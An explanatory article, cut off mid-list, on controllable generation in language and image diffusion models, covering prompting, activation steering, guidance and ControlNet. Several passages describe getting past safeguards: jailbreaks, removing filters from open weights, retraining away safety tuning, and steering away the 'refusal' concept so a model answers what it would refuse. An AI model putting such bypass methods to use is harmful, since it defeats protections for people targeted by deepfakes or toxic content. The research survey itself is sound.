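# Controllable generation in language and image diffusion models, and its misuse

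## What does it mean to control a generative model?

Controllable generation is the set of methods that make a generative model produce output with chosen properties. A generative model is a program that learns patterns from many examples and produces new examples of the same kind, such as text or pictures. The chosen property may be a topic, a tone, a pose or the face of a particular person. For text, *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, lists safety, sentiment, theme and linguistic style among the properties usually controlled. Much of the work concerns large language models, which write text, and image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which make pictures. The methods have legitimate uses, but many of their developers warn that people can also use them to do harm.

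### How the models produce output

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability sits on "Paris". After "My favourite colour is", it spreads over a dozen words, and different runs can give different answers. The probability of a whole text x is the product of these single steps:

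p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

*Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) points out that nothing in this loop checks whether the text is true, useful or harmful. Anyone who wants text with a particular property has to shift the probabilities or discard the results that lack it.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, developers take a real picture x₀, add random noise ε at a known strength σ, and have a neural network estimate the noise from the spoiled picture. *Pre-trained Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Are Versatile Representation Learners for Control* (2024) gives the quantity that training makes as small as possible, the average squared error of that estimate:

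average of ‖ε − ε̂(x₀ + σε, t)‖²

Here ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise and t marks the noise level, which runs from a faint grain to pure static. To make a new picture, the software starts from static, runs the network to estimate the noise, subtracts part of it and repeats. The original method took about a thousand steps, but later samplers need far fewer. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as a refinement from coarse structure to fine detail. The repetition makes sampling slow, but it also allows adjustments to the picture at every step.

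### From p(x) to p(x given c)

Without any condition, both kinds of model sample from p(x): some text or some picture, in roughly the proportions that the training data suggest. Control replaces this with p(x | c), the distribution of outputs given a condition c. Conditioning means giving the model that extra information. For a chatbot, c is the prompt, and every token probability in the product above now depends on it. Bayes' rule shows what the change involves:

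p(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)

The factor p(x) is high for outputs that look like real pictures or real prose, and p(c | x) is high for outputs that fit the condition. A picture of a red bicycle on a beach has to score well on both. Guidance changes the sampling process so that outputs match the condition more strongly. In a diffusion model, it adds a term at each denoising step, which requires no retraining.

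The condition can also be an image. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduces ControlNet, an extra network that lets Stable Diffusion follow an edge drawing, a depth map or a human pose. A stick figure can show the exact angle of a raised arm more easily than a sentence can describe it.

Some control methods are not conditioning in this strict sense. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples. This changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and so replaces p(x) itself with a different distribution. A user may not be able to tell from the output whether a model was conditioned or fine-tuned, but a user can type in a condition, whereas changing the weights requires some kind of access to them.

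### Who can reach which controls

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, places models on a scale of access from fully closed to fully open. Three levels of access matter most for control. Users of a hosted service reach the model through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). Fine-tuning customers supply training examples, and the provider trains a custom version of the model without handing over its weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights.

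| Where control applies | User of a hosted service | Fine-tuning customer | Anyone with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reference images | If the service accepts them | If the service accepts them | Yes, if the model or an add-on supports them |
| Sampling procedure | Only settings the provider exposes | Only settings the provider exposes | Yes |
| Internal activations | No | Usually no | Yes |
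| Weights | No | Indirectly, through the provider | Yes |

Activation steering strengthens or weakens a behaviour by changing a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while it runs. Adding an adapter, a small file of extra weights, can often change behaviour without retraining the whole model.

Security researchers have their own terms for these levels of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as access to only a model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside the model, such as its activations or sampling probabilities. White-box access is full access to the model, including the ability to fine-tune it.

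The right-hand column needs a qualification. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. This applies less to small models, many of which run on a home computer. Tse and colleagues also stress that a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can recall the copies of an open one.

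### Safety tuning and other safeguards

A safeguard is any measure against harmful output. Safety tuning is training that changes a model's weights so that it refuses or avoids such output. A common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and training then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher. Developers may add adversarial training, in which they create inputs meant to make the model fail and train it to handle them. Safety tuning is itself a form of controllable generation, in which the developer chooses the property to control.

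Other safeguards work before training or around the finished model. Developers can remove harmful material from the training data. For example, some may filter out pictures of nudity, because an image model trained on them is easier to misuse for sexual deepfakes. Input filters screen the prompt before it reaches the model, and output filters screen what the model generates before the user sees it. Providers can monitor use, close accounts and restrict who gets access. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the output, can help identify AI-generated material afterwards, but they do not prevent misuse by themselves.

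How well safety tuning and filters hold up depends on the user's access to the model. Someone with only a prompt box has to find a wording that gets past both, called a jailbreak. Someone running the model on their own machine can leave the filters out, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as trivial. Safety tuning is part of the downloaded weights, but the user can change it by training them further.

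### Reachable, controllable, calibrated

So far, "control" has meant trying to steer a model's output, which may not work. Engineers who design autopilots use control theory to work out what a system can be made to do. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Apple, applies this theory to generative models. It treats a conversation as a system with a starting text, a series of user inputs, a series of outputs and a measurement of each output, such as a formality score between 0 and 1 or the number of cars in a picture.

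- The **reachable set** contains every measurement value that some allowed series of inputs can produce, by a given turn, from one given starting text.
- The **controllable set** contains the values that are reachable from every starting text. In their experiments Cheng and colleagues relax "every" to at least 90%.
- **Calibration** is the match between request and result. A user who asks for formality 0.3 should get about 0.3.

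A system can have a large controllable set and still be badly calibrated, like a thermostat that can produce any temperature but has scrambled numbers on its dial.

No one can work out these sets from a large model's equations, so Cheng and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They cut the range of measurements into N bins, draw inputs at random from a chosen distribution, and note which bins the outputs fall into. The question is how many tries they need. Take a bin that outputs hit with probability at least p. The chance that m independent tries all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing any of the N bins that are this likely is then at most N(1 − p)^m. Requiring this to be no more than δ, the acceptable risk of error, gives

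m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

together with a minor requirement that m be at least N. For formality with a tolerance of 0.1 there are 10 bins. With p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives log(0.005)/log(0.95) = 5.298/0.0513 = 103.3, so 104 samples suffice. When Cheng and colleagues ran the procedure 200 times on one model, about 40 samples turned out to be enough, which makes the bound cautious by a factor of about 2.5. The bound needs no knowledge of the model's internals, so an outsider can apply it to a hosted service.

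To estimate the controllable set, this procedure is repeated from k starting texts, and only the bins that every run reached are kept. k must be at least log(εδ′)/log(1 − α), where 1 − α is the share of starting texts from which a bin must be reachable, ε is the tolerated error in the set and δ′ is the risk of exceeding that error. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ′ = 0.05, at least 57 starting texts are needed. Each run also needs a smaller δ than it would alone, because the risks of error add up across runs.

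The choice of p deserves more attention than it might seem to. The guarantee ignores any bin that outputs hit less often than p. For formality this hardly matters, but an output that appears once in a hundred tries can matter a great deal if it is dangerous. Cheng and colleagues give an example about toxic text with p = 0.001 and 8 bins, for which the formula requires 5,073 samples. (They print 2,204, apparently from mixing base-10 and natural logarithms.)

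### How well control works in practice

Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile, and their formality experiment shows why. They asked three small language models for a story at a randomly chosen level of formality, and after each miss they reported the score and asked again, for up to five turns. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models covered the whole range. With five worked examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot after feedback, even though it stated both the requested and the achieved score. Larger models did better, but a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, given no examples, still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking levels at random.

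A model's controllability on one task did not reliably predict its controllability on another. When the task was to write sentences with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B could be controlled over 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B over 18%, and Qwen3-4B over only 7%, partly because Qwen3-4B defaulted to stock sentences about a cat on a mat. Yet Qwen3-4B was perfectly controllable when the task was to produce an odd or an even number, and Gemma3-4B was not.

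The image models had similar trouble. Cheng and colleagues asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, using 80 kinds of object. For the best model, FLUX-s, the requested and actual counts had a median correlation above 0.9, but the typical error was about 3.5 objects. When the prompt named a corner of the picture, models tended to put the object in the centre. FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, produced the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1.

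These were small models, and stronger ones would presumably do better on such simple tasks. But even with stronger models, each result would hold only for the inputs the researchers chose, so "unreachable" means unreachable with those prompts. Someone with a jailbreak or access to the weights has a different set of inputs, and therefore a different reachable set. A finding that ordinary prompts cannot produce some harmful output is therefore weak evidence about what a determined person could get.

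Other experiments support the view that prompting is an unreliable way to control a model. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), participants saw a picture generated by an image model and tried to recreate it by prompting the same model, so the model could certainly produce something like the target. Across ten models, raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth try was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Letting people pick among suggested images instead of rewriting their prompts more than doubled the improvement, so much of the difficulty evidently came from having to express changes in words.

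Another problem with controlling text is that changing one property can have side effects on others. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite passages to requested levels of reading difficulty, formality, lexical diversity and length. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in their main comparison, had a median error of 0.452, against 0.770 for levels picked at random. Much of the change it made was in properties it had not been asked to alter.

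Deeper access to a model does not automatically bring finer control. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) compared prompting with activation steering, which alters the model's internal activations. It scored both from 0 to 4 on a scale that combined success at the target, fluency and adherence to the instruction. On Gemma-2-9B, one common steering method scored 2.76 when the target was a broad trait such as enthusiasm, but 0.07 when it was a specific word or marker. Prompting scored around 3 throughout. Activation steering may still matter for misuse, since a person can apply it where the model would refuse a prompt.

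Better control methods narrow the gap between what a model can produce and what a given person can get out of it. This helps an illustrator who needs a particular pose, but it also helps someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague. A new method adds little harm if that second person could already make the picture with a plain prompt or ordinary editing software. It may add a lot if they previously lacked the skill or were blocked by a safeguard.

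## How can a language model's output be controlled?

Prompting alone already gives a lot of control over text, so other methods should be judged by what they add to it. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2026) sorts control methods by the part of the system they change: the prompt, the weights, the activations, or the step that picks the next token.

### Prompts and control codes

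Most chatbots have a system prompt, which is an instruction that the operator places before whatever the user types. A shop might tell its customer-service bot to stay cheerful and discuss only orders. The model processes the system prompt like any other part of the prompt, and gives it priority only because developers train the model to do so.

An older approach built the controls into the model. CTRL, which Nitish Keskar and colleagues released in 2019, was trained on text labeled with "control codes" for properties such as domain and style. A user who put a code at the start of a prompt got text of that kind. *DLM-SWAI* (An and Han, 2026) points out that such methods typically need new data and more training for each new property. Plain English instructions don't have this limit, and control codes lost most of their appeal once models learned to follow instructions.

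Prompting also does little harm to the quality of the text. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models on summarising conversations, news stories and scientific papers. Adding a phrase about optimistic viewpoints or simple language to the instruction had a negligible effect on the quality of the summaries. The added phrase changed their tone or difficulty more in large models than in small ones.

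Prompts don't give users precise control over the strength of an attribute. A user can ask for "slightly" or "extremely" formal prose, but those words don't correspond to fixed amounts, and the formality experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that models can badly miss even a numerical target. A model can also refuse the request.

### Reweighting the next token

Someone who can see and change the token probabilities can train a classifier to steer the output, instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction. The classifier is a second, usually smaller model that estimates how likely a text x is to have some attribute a. The two models are then combined using Bayes' rule, as before: p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x).

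Suppose the text so far is "The film was", and only two tokens are possible. The language model gives "dull" a probability of 0.6 and "lovely" 0.4. A classifier for positive sentiment scores them 0.2 and 0.9. The products are

- "dull": 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- "lovely": 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

and dividing each by their sum, 0.48, gives 0.25 and 0.75. The less likely word is now three times as likely as the other. Raising the classifier's scores to a power makes the push stronger. With squared scores, the probabilities become about 0.07 and 0.93.

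The difficulty is estimating p(a | x) for an unfinished text. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) describes three earlier solutions. FUDGE trains a classifier on every opening fragment of the labelled texts, so that it learns to predict from a fragment whether the finished text will have the attribute. GeDi derives p(a | x) from the probabilities of a language model trained to write with a given attribute. DExperts uses two extra models, one trained on desirable text and one on undesirable text, and shifts the main model's predictions towards the first and away from the second.

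These methods can control a model that has never learned to follow instructions, which was normal in the GPT-2 era. They require labelled data, an extra model that runs at every token, and access to the sampling procedure, which hosted services restrict.

Methods that alter a model's word probabilities as it writes from left to right have to judge the text before it is finished. "The plot is not" looks like the start of a complaint, but it may continue "dull for a moment". Kumar and colleagues argue that attributes belong to the whole text and are hard to judge from its beginning, that several constraints are hard to balance at once, and that altering the probabilities can damage fluency. Their method, MuCoLA, starts with a random token in every position and revises the entire passage for up to 250 rounds. The user sets thresholds, such as a toxicity probability below 0.1. A penalty grows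 while the text breaks a threshold and fades once the text meets it, so the later revisions are guided mostly by the ordinary language model. MuCoLA uses gradients, which show how a small change in each token's vector would affect the score, so in practice it requires access to the model's weights.

### Training the property in

Fine-tuning moves the property into the weights, so no classifier has to run afterwards. Preference training is fine-tuning on comparisons between answers. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, also penalises drift from the original model. If r(x) is an answer's score from the reward model, which predicts people's rankings, and β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result is

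p*(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

This becomes the classifier formula when β = 1 and the reward is the logarithm of p(a | x). Preference training therefore aims at the same kind of reweighting, but it works on whole answers and stores the result in the model's parameters. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, skips the separate reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

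Fine-tuning can teach a model a way of responding that would take pages to describe in a prompt, but each property needs its own data and training run. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared control methods on 500 concepts in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, but had enough compute to fine-tune all the weights for only 20 of them. Training a LoRA adapter takes less compute because it adjusts far fewer parameters, so they were able to train one for every concept, each from 72 pairs of example responses.

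Fine-tuning also fixes the strength of the change in advance. Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022) add in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* that separately fine-tuned controls do not combine. For example, tuning one model for positive sentiment and another for non-toxic text does not produce a model that does both. Adapters have since made controls easier to combine, but combining them is still not reliable.

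### Adding a vector to the activations

Activation steering relies on the finding that many properties of text correspond roughly to directions among a model's activations. To find such a direction, Braun and colleagues collected 100 pairs of texts for sentiment, each pair on the same subject but with opposite tone. They ran the texts through the model, recorded the activations a at one layer, and averaged the differences:

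s = average of [a(positive text) − a(negative text)]

While the model writes, the software replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with h + λs, where s is a fixed vector that represents a property of the text and λ is the steering strength. A positive λ pushes the output towards the property and a negative λ pushes it away. More elaborate versions, such as Activation Transport, replace the fixed vector with a change that depends on the current activation.

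The method can adjust a property of the output by degrees, which prompting can't, without retraining the model. The following averages come from news summaries by the smallest Llama model that Braun and colleagues tested, which has about one billion parameters. The prompts either encouraged or discouraged each property.

| Property | λ = −2 | λ = −1 | Discouraging prompt | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
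|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Focus on a chosen topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

A strength of 1 has about the same effect as a one-sentence instruction, and a strength of 2 has a much larger effect. In the larger models, the two methods were about equally effective.

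Beyond a steering strength of 2 in either direction, the quality of the summaries fell substantially in every model. At first the summaries contained invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events that were not in the article. At higher strengths they broke down into repetition of a few associated words. At a strength of 5, even the topic score fell, because the text was no longer coherent enough to have a topic. Larger models could be steered more strongly before their summaries broke down. Steering towards toxicity damaged quality most easily. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, quality dropped sharply above a strength of 1, while toxic language appeared only from about 2 upwards, mostly as loops of abusive words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety tuning.

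A simplified calculation shows why a large multiple spoils the text. Suppose the software adds the vector at the last layer, just before the model turns activations into token scores through a matrix W. The scores become

W(h + λs) = Wh + λWs

The term Wh depends on the prompt, but λWs is the same for every prompt and position. If the prompt gives the right word a lead of 3 points over a word that the steering vector favours, each unit of λ might reduce that lead by one point. If these were the only two possible words, the right word would have a probability of 88% at λ = 1, 12% at λ = 5 and less than 0.1% at λ = 10. At λ = 10, the model would produce the favoured word almost regardless of the prompt. In practice, the vector is usually added at an earlier layer and the later layers transform it, so the decline is less regular. Large additions at an earlier layer also push activations into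 ranges that the later layers were not trained on.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful mathematical model, in which steering too strongly concentrates probability on a few tokens and makes the output effectively independent of the prompt. The paper recommends finding the highest strength that avoids this collapse, then searching below it for the strength that has the most effect without exceeding a fixed loss of quality.

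Another remedy is to combine weaker steering with prompting. Using steering alone on a twelve-billion-parameter Gemma model, Braun and colleagues needed a strength of about 1.5 to move average sentiment by half a point. When they added a prompt that encouraged the shift, they needed a strength of only 0.5. Combining the two at moderate steering strengths also produced strongly toxic summaries without a complete breakdown of the text, which did not happen with either technique alone. Testing each technique separately can therefore underestimate what a person could produce by using both.

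### Steering hundreds of concepts

The most prominent recent work on steering aims at breadth. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, set out a method for finding concept vectors, and *Science* published the later version in February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. Instead of subtracting averages, they train a predictor f at each layer to tell from the activations whether a prompt involves the concept. They then compute the matrix

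M = average of ∇f ∇fᵀ

where ∇f shows which changes to the activations would most alter the prediction. The procedure trains the predictor again with M as a guide to which directions matter, and repeats. The direction that ends up with the most influence becomes the concept vector for that layer. To steer, the software adds a multiple of each layer's vector at that layer. Adding several concepts at once can also work, and one example in the preprint combined dishonesty with Shakespearean English.

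The *Science* study covered 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, areas of expertise, places a person might love, and personas. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes the training set for "conspiracy theorist" as 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 on other subjects. When the researchers strengthened that concept and asked a model about a famous Apollo 17 photograph of Earth, the model answered like a conspiracy theorist. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding a concept and steering towards it took under a minute on one A100 graphics processor and required fewer than 500 training samples. Steering improved translation from Python to C++, and weakening the concept of refusal led a model to answer requests it would normally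 turn down. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. The researchers could not test closed models such as Claude.

The same vectors can also be used for monitoring. On HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers, a detector built on the activations of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was right 93.8% of the time in the preprint's main test. GPT-4o, a much larger model that only read the text, scored 65.2%.

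The earlier method works much better for some kinds of concept than for others. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) applied it to all 512 concepts on that Llama model. (Radhakrishnan also worked on the *Science* study.) It succeeded with 49.3% of them overall, ranging from 99% of moods to about 10% of fears. The method read the activations at one formatting token near the end of the prompt, and reading them two tokens earlier raised the success rate for fears to 74.5%. Davarmanesh and colleagues then chose the token separately for each layer, according to how strongly it attended to the words that introduced the concept. This change alone raised the overall rate to 78.2%. Adding a finer measure of how strongly each prompt activated the concept, and a better choice of layers, raised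 it to about 95%.

So a failure to steer a model towards something may be due more to the steering method than to the model. This matters for safety testing, where a low success rate could be mistaken for resistance to steering.

These rates measure how often the concept appears, but not what else changes in the output. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, measuring fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety as well as the target concept. Any activation steering method that beat a good prompt at expressing the concept also did more damage on the other measures. One of the strongest methods raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered the other scores by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. Methods that trained their intervention generally offered a better trade-off than those that only computed a direction. When the researchers switched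 the prompts from English to other languages, the concept often still appeared, but fluency and relevance declined more.

This result is compatible with the finding by Braun and colleagues that steering was stronger than prompting in small models. Yang and colleagues compared the overall balance of benefit and damage, and steering can still reach strengths that a prompt cannot. Yang and colleagues also used better prompts, since a language model wrote a separate one for each concept, while Braun and colleagues added a stock phrase. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a smaller test on two Llama models, also found prompting best overall, and steering alone made the answers less coherent.

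Other studies found that success is hard to predict. In *SteeringControl* (2025), results depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, and a poor combination could severely disturb behaviours that were not meant to change. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that success also varies with the prompt and the steering strength. It offers a way to predict from early activations whether an attempt will succeed, which would save the user from generating a full answer at every setting. Some models can also recover from steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards the topic of body positions while it answered a mathematics question, and found that it could correct itself and return to the problem. They did not test steering towards harmful content,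 so this is not yet evidence that such recovery protects against misuse.

For most everyday purposes, a well-written prompt still works better than activation steering. Steering is useful when someone needs to adjust the strength of an effect continuously, wants a stronger effect than instructions produce, or has a model that refuses the instruction. It is uncertain how far this applies to the strongest current models. Prompting improves more with scale than steering does, but larger models are also easier to steer, and outsiders cannot compare the two methods on closed systems.

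### Text diffusion models

Some language models do not write from left to right. They refine a whole passage over many steps, much as an image model refines a picture, and this removes the obstacle that troubled FUDGE and its relatives. Diffusion-LM, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts with a row of random vectors and gradually denoises them into vectors that stand for words. At each step a classifier looks at the entire noisy sentence, and the software nudges the vectors in the direction

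∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) + ∇ log p(c | xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the noisy sentence at step t. The first term keeps the sentence fluent and the second moves it towards the condition c. Because the classifier takes the whole sentence as input, c can be as complex as a complete grammatical structure. Across the tasks that used a classifier, Li and colleagues nearly doubled the success rate of earlier methods that left the language model frozen, and matched or beat fine-tuning. Converting the denoised vectors back to words was hard because they often fell between two words. One fix was to replace each vector with that of the nearest word during generation as well as at the end.

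Most later text diffusion models start with a row of blanks, called masks, instead of random vectors. They predict all the blanks at once, keep the most confident predictions, and repeat the process for the remaining blanks. One of these models, Steerling-8B, was designed to be controllable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains that users can trace its output to human-understandable concepts inside the model and adjust those concepts without retraining.

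DLM-SWAI, from May 2026, works with existing models and needs neither a classifier nor access to activations. An and Han count how often each token occurs in texts with the desired property and in texts without it, and turn the counts into a score s for each token. During generation the software adds

λ · clip(s, −8, 8)

to the model's score for that token, in every blank and at every step. The clip function cuts off extreme values. At λ = 0.5 the largest possible addition is 4, which multiplies a token's odds by e⁴, or about 55. The bias also affects which blanks the software fills first, so an early choice can shape the rest of the passage. An and Han tested the method on rewriting text to one of three reading levels and one of three levels of politeness, and measured how often the result matched the request:

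| Method | Reading level, LLaDA-8B | Reading level, Dream-7B | Politeness, LLaDA-8B | Politeness, Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 34.9% | 30.5% | 63.2% | 52.6% |
| Activation steering | 40.5% | 25.6% | 31.0% | 42.5% |
| DLM-SWAI | 56.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% | 60.5% |

The gains on reading level are large, given that guessing would score about 33%. The politeness results are less convincing. Another language model graded the outputs, and on the original texts its grades matched the human politeness labels only 72% of the time. With 200 samples, a lead of 0.8 percentage points is too small to be evidence of an improvement.

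Too high a control strength, λ, degrades the text here too. At λ = 2, a request for a polite rewrite produced little more than "for you" repeated. Measured accuracy still rose as λ grew, so a test of control alone would have given the gibberish a higher score.

Toxicity was again easier to remove than to add. With DLM-SWAI, the output matched requests for non-toxic text 92.5% of the time. It matched requests for toxic text 15.4% of the time, compared with 30% for a plain prompt. An and Han attribute the gap to the models' safety tuning. They also warn that the scoring method itself works the same way in either direction, and that someone could build the table from harmful text.

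## How can an image diffusion model's output be controlled?

A prompt guides an image model much as it guides a chatbot, but words describe a picture only loosely. "A dog on a beach" doesn't specify the dog's breed, pose or position, and even a long description can't fully capture how one particular dog looks. Some control methods make the model follow the prompt more closely, and others supply information that a prompt can't convey.

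### Guidance

The classifiers that reweight a language model's next token have a counterpart for pictures. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained a classifier to recognise the contents of noisy pictures. At each step their software uses the gradient ∇ log p(c | xₜ), as Diffusion-LM later did for text, to push the noisy picture xₜ towards the requested class c. The next, slightly cleaner picture normally comes from a distribution with mean μ. Classifier guidance moves that mean to

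μ + sΣ ∇ log p(c | xₜ)

where Σ is the variance of the noise at that step and s is the guidance scale.

Bayes' rule gives s = 1, but this was too weak for a model trained without class labels. The classifier gave the finished pictures about a 50% chance of belonging to the right class, but they didn't look like that class to the researchers. With larger values of s, the classifier's confidence rose to nearly 100%, and at s = 10 the model produced convincing Pembroke Welsh corgis. Multiplying the gradient by s has the same effect as raising p(c | x) to the power s, like squaring the sentiment scores in the film example.

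Stronger guidance makes a model's outputs less varied. For a model that already took the class as an input, guidance at a scale of 10 raised precision, the share of outputs that resemble real pictures, from 0.69 to 0.88. Recall, which measures how much of the variety of real pictures the model covers, fell from 0.63 to 0.32.

A classifier can recognise only a limited number of classes, which *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives as a reason why it cannot guide a picture towards a complicated description. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the need for one. During training they delete the condition from some examples at random, so that one network learns to estimate the noise both with and without it. During sampling the software runs the network twice at each step and exaggerates the difference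 between the two estimates:

ε̃ = ε_u + s(ε_c − ε_u)

Here ε_u is the estimate with an empty prompt and ε_c is the estimate with the user's prompt. Each estimate is a long list of numbers, and the formula applies to every number separately. Suppose one of them is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At a scale of 7.5, a common default for Stable Diffusion, the result is

0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45

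A scale of 1 would give 0.5, the ordinary conditional estimate. (Ho and Salimans write the formula as (1 + w)ε_c − wε_u, where w = s − 1, so a scale of 7.5 is w = 6.5 in their notation.)

The method needs no separate classifier because Bayes' rule lets the diffusion model act as one. Since p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c)/p(x), the difference between the two noise estimates can replace the classifier's gradient. Ho and Salimans caution that this is exact only if the estimates are perfect, and that the difference computed by a real network may not be the gradient of any classifier. The value 2.45 lies far outside the range between the two estimates, and very high scales tend to produce oversaturated pictures.

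A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt with a description of what the user does not want. The formula becomes ε̃ = ε_n + s(ε_c − ε_n), where ε_n is the estimate made with the negative prompt. If the negative prompt is "hat" and its estimate for the same number is 0.6, the result is 0.6 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.15, which moves the number away from the estimate for "hat". This often works better than writing "no hat" in the main prompt, because captions seldom mention what a picture lacks, and the word "hat" may itself produce one.

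A negative prompt cannot guarantee that something stays out of the picture. Suppose the main prompt is "a cowboy", and both estimates contain the same contribution h from a hat. The formula then gives 7.5h − 6.5h = h, so the hat's contribution keeps its ordinary strength. A negative prompt also works only if the model connects its words with the right visual features. Fast models that skip the second run, such as FLUX.1 schnell, have no empty-prompt estimate for a negative prompt to replace. On an open-weight model, a negative prompt is a weak safeguard because the user can delete it.

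### Poses, edges and depth maps

Guidance makes a picture fit the prompt better but adds no information about where things should go. ControlNet lets the user supply that information in a map of the picture, which serves as a second condition alongside the prompt. Software can extract the map from an existing photo, so a user who wants a certain pose does not have to draw it.

Stable Diffusion's network consists of 25 blocks. Zhang and colleagues freeze all of them, then make a trainable copy of the 12 blocks that encode the picture and the one in the middle. The copy receives the map and feeds its results back into the frozen network. If F is a frozen block, F′ its copy, x the block's normal input and c the encoded map, the combined output is

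y = F(x) + Z₂(F′(x + Z₁(c)))

Z₁ and Z₂ are "zero convolutions", simple layers whose weights all start at zero. The second term is therefore zero when training begins, and the combined network behaves exactly like the original. The layers can still learn because the adjustment to each weight depends on the layer's input, which is not zero.

When Zhang and colleagues started the connecting layers with random weights instead of zeros, performance dropped to about the level of a much smaller add-on without the copied blocks. With zero convolutions, the network produces good pictures throughout training. The pictures don't match the map at first, then begin to match it quite suddenly, usually within 10,000 training steps.

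Training a ControlNet takes much less computation than training an image model. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 trained a version that follows depth maps, using more than 12 million pictures and thousands of hours of processing on a cluster. Zhang and colleagues trained a ControlNet for the same task with 200,000 pictures in five days on one consumer graphics card. After studying 100 examples from each system, 12 people tried to tell which system had made each new picture. They were right 52% of the time, close to chance.

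A diffusion model given a map of what should appear where does not follow it perfectly. In one test, the map marked regions such as sky, road and building, and a separate program identified the regions in the finished picture. The overlap between requested and recognised regions averaged 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. Earlier methods scored between 0.21 and 0.31. The program scored only 0.58 on real photos, so part of the shortfall comes from the measurement.

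Most users never train a ControlNet because they can download a trained one. A ControlNet also works with many customised versions of the same base model without further training, and users can combine a pose map with a depth map by adding the outputs of two ControlNets. The design is still in use, for example in *Text2Thermal* (2026), which builds on it to generate thermal images.

### Teaching the model a particular subject

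A pose map controls a person's pose but not their identity. Personalisation teaches the model to depict a specific person or object from a few pictures. Two methods for doing this appeared in August 2022, and both link the subject to a word that the user can then put in any prompt.

Textual inversion, the method of Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, leaves the model untouched. A text-to-image model turns every token of the prompt into a vector before doing anything else with it. Gal and colleagues add a made-up word, S*, and search for the vector v that best reproduces three to five pictures of the subject:

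1. Start v at the vector of an ordinary word for the subject, such as "cat".
2. Add noise to one of the pictures and have the model estimate that noise, with a prompt such as "a photo of S*".
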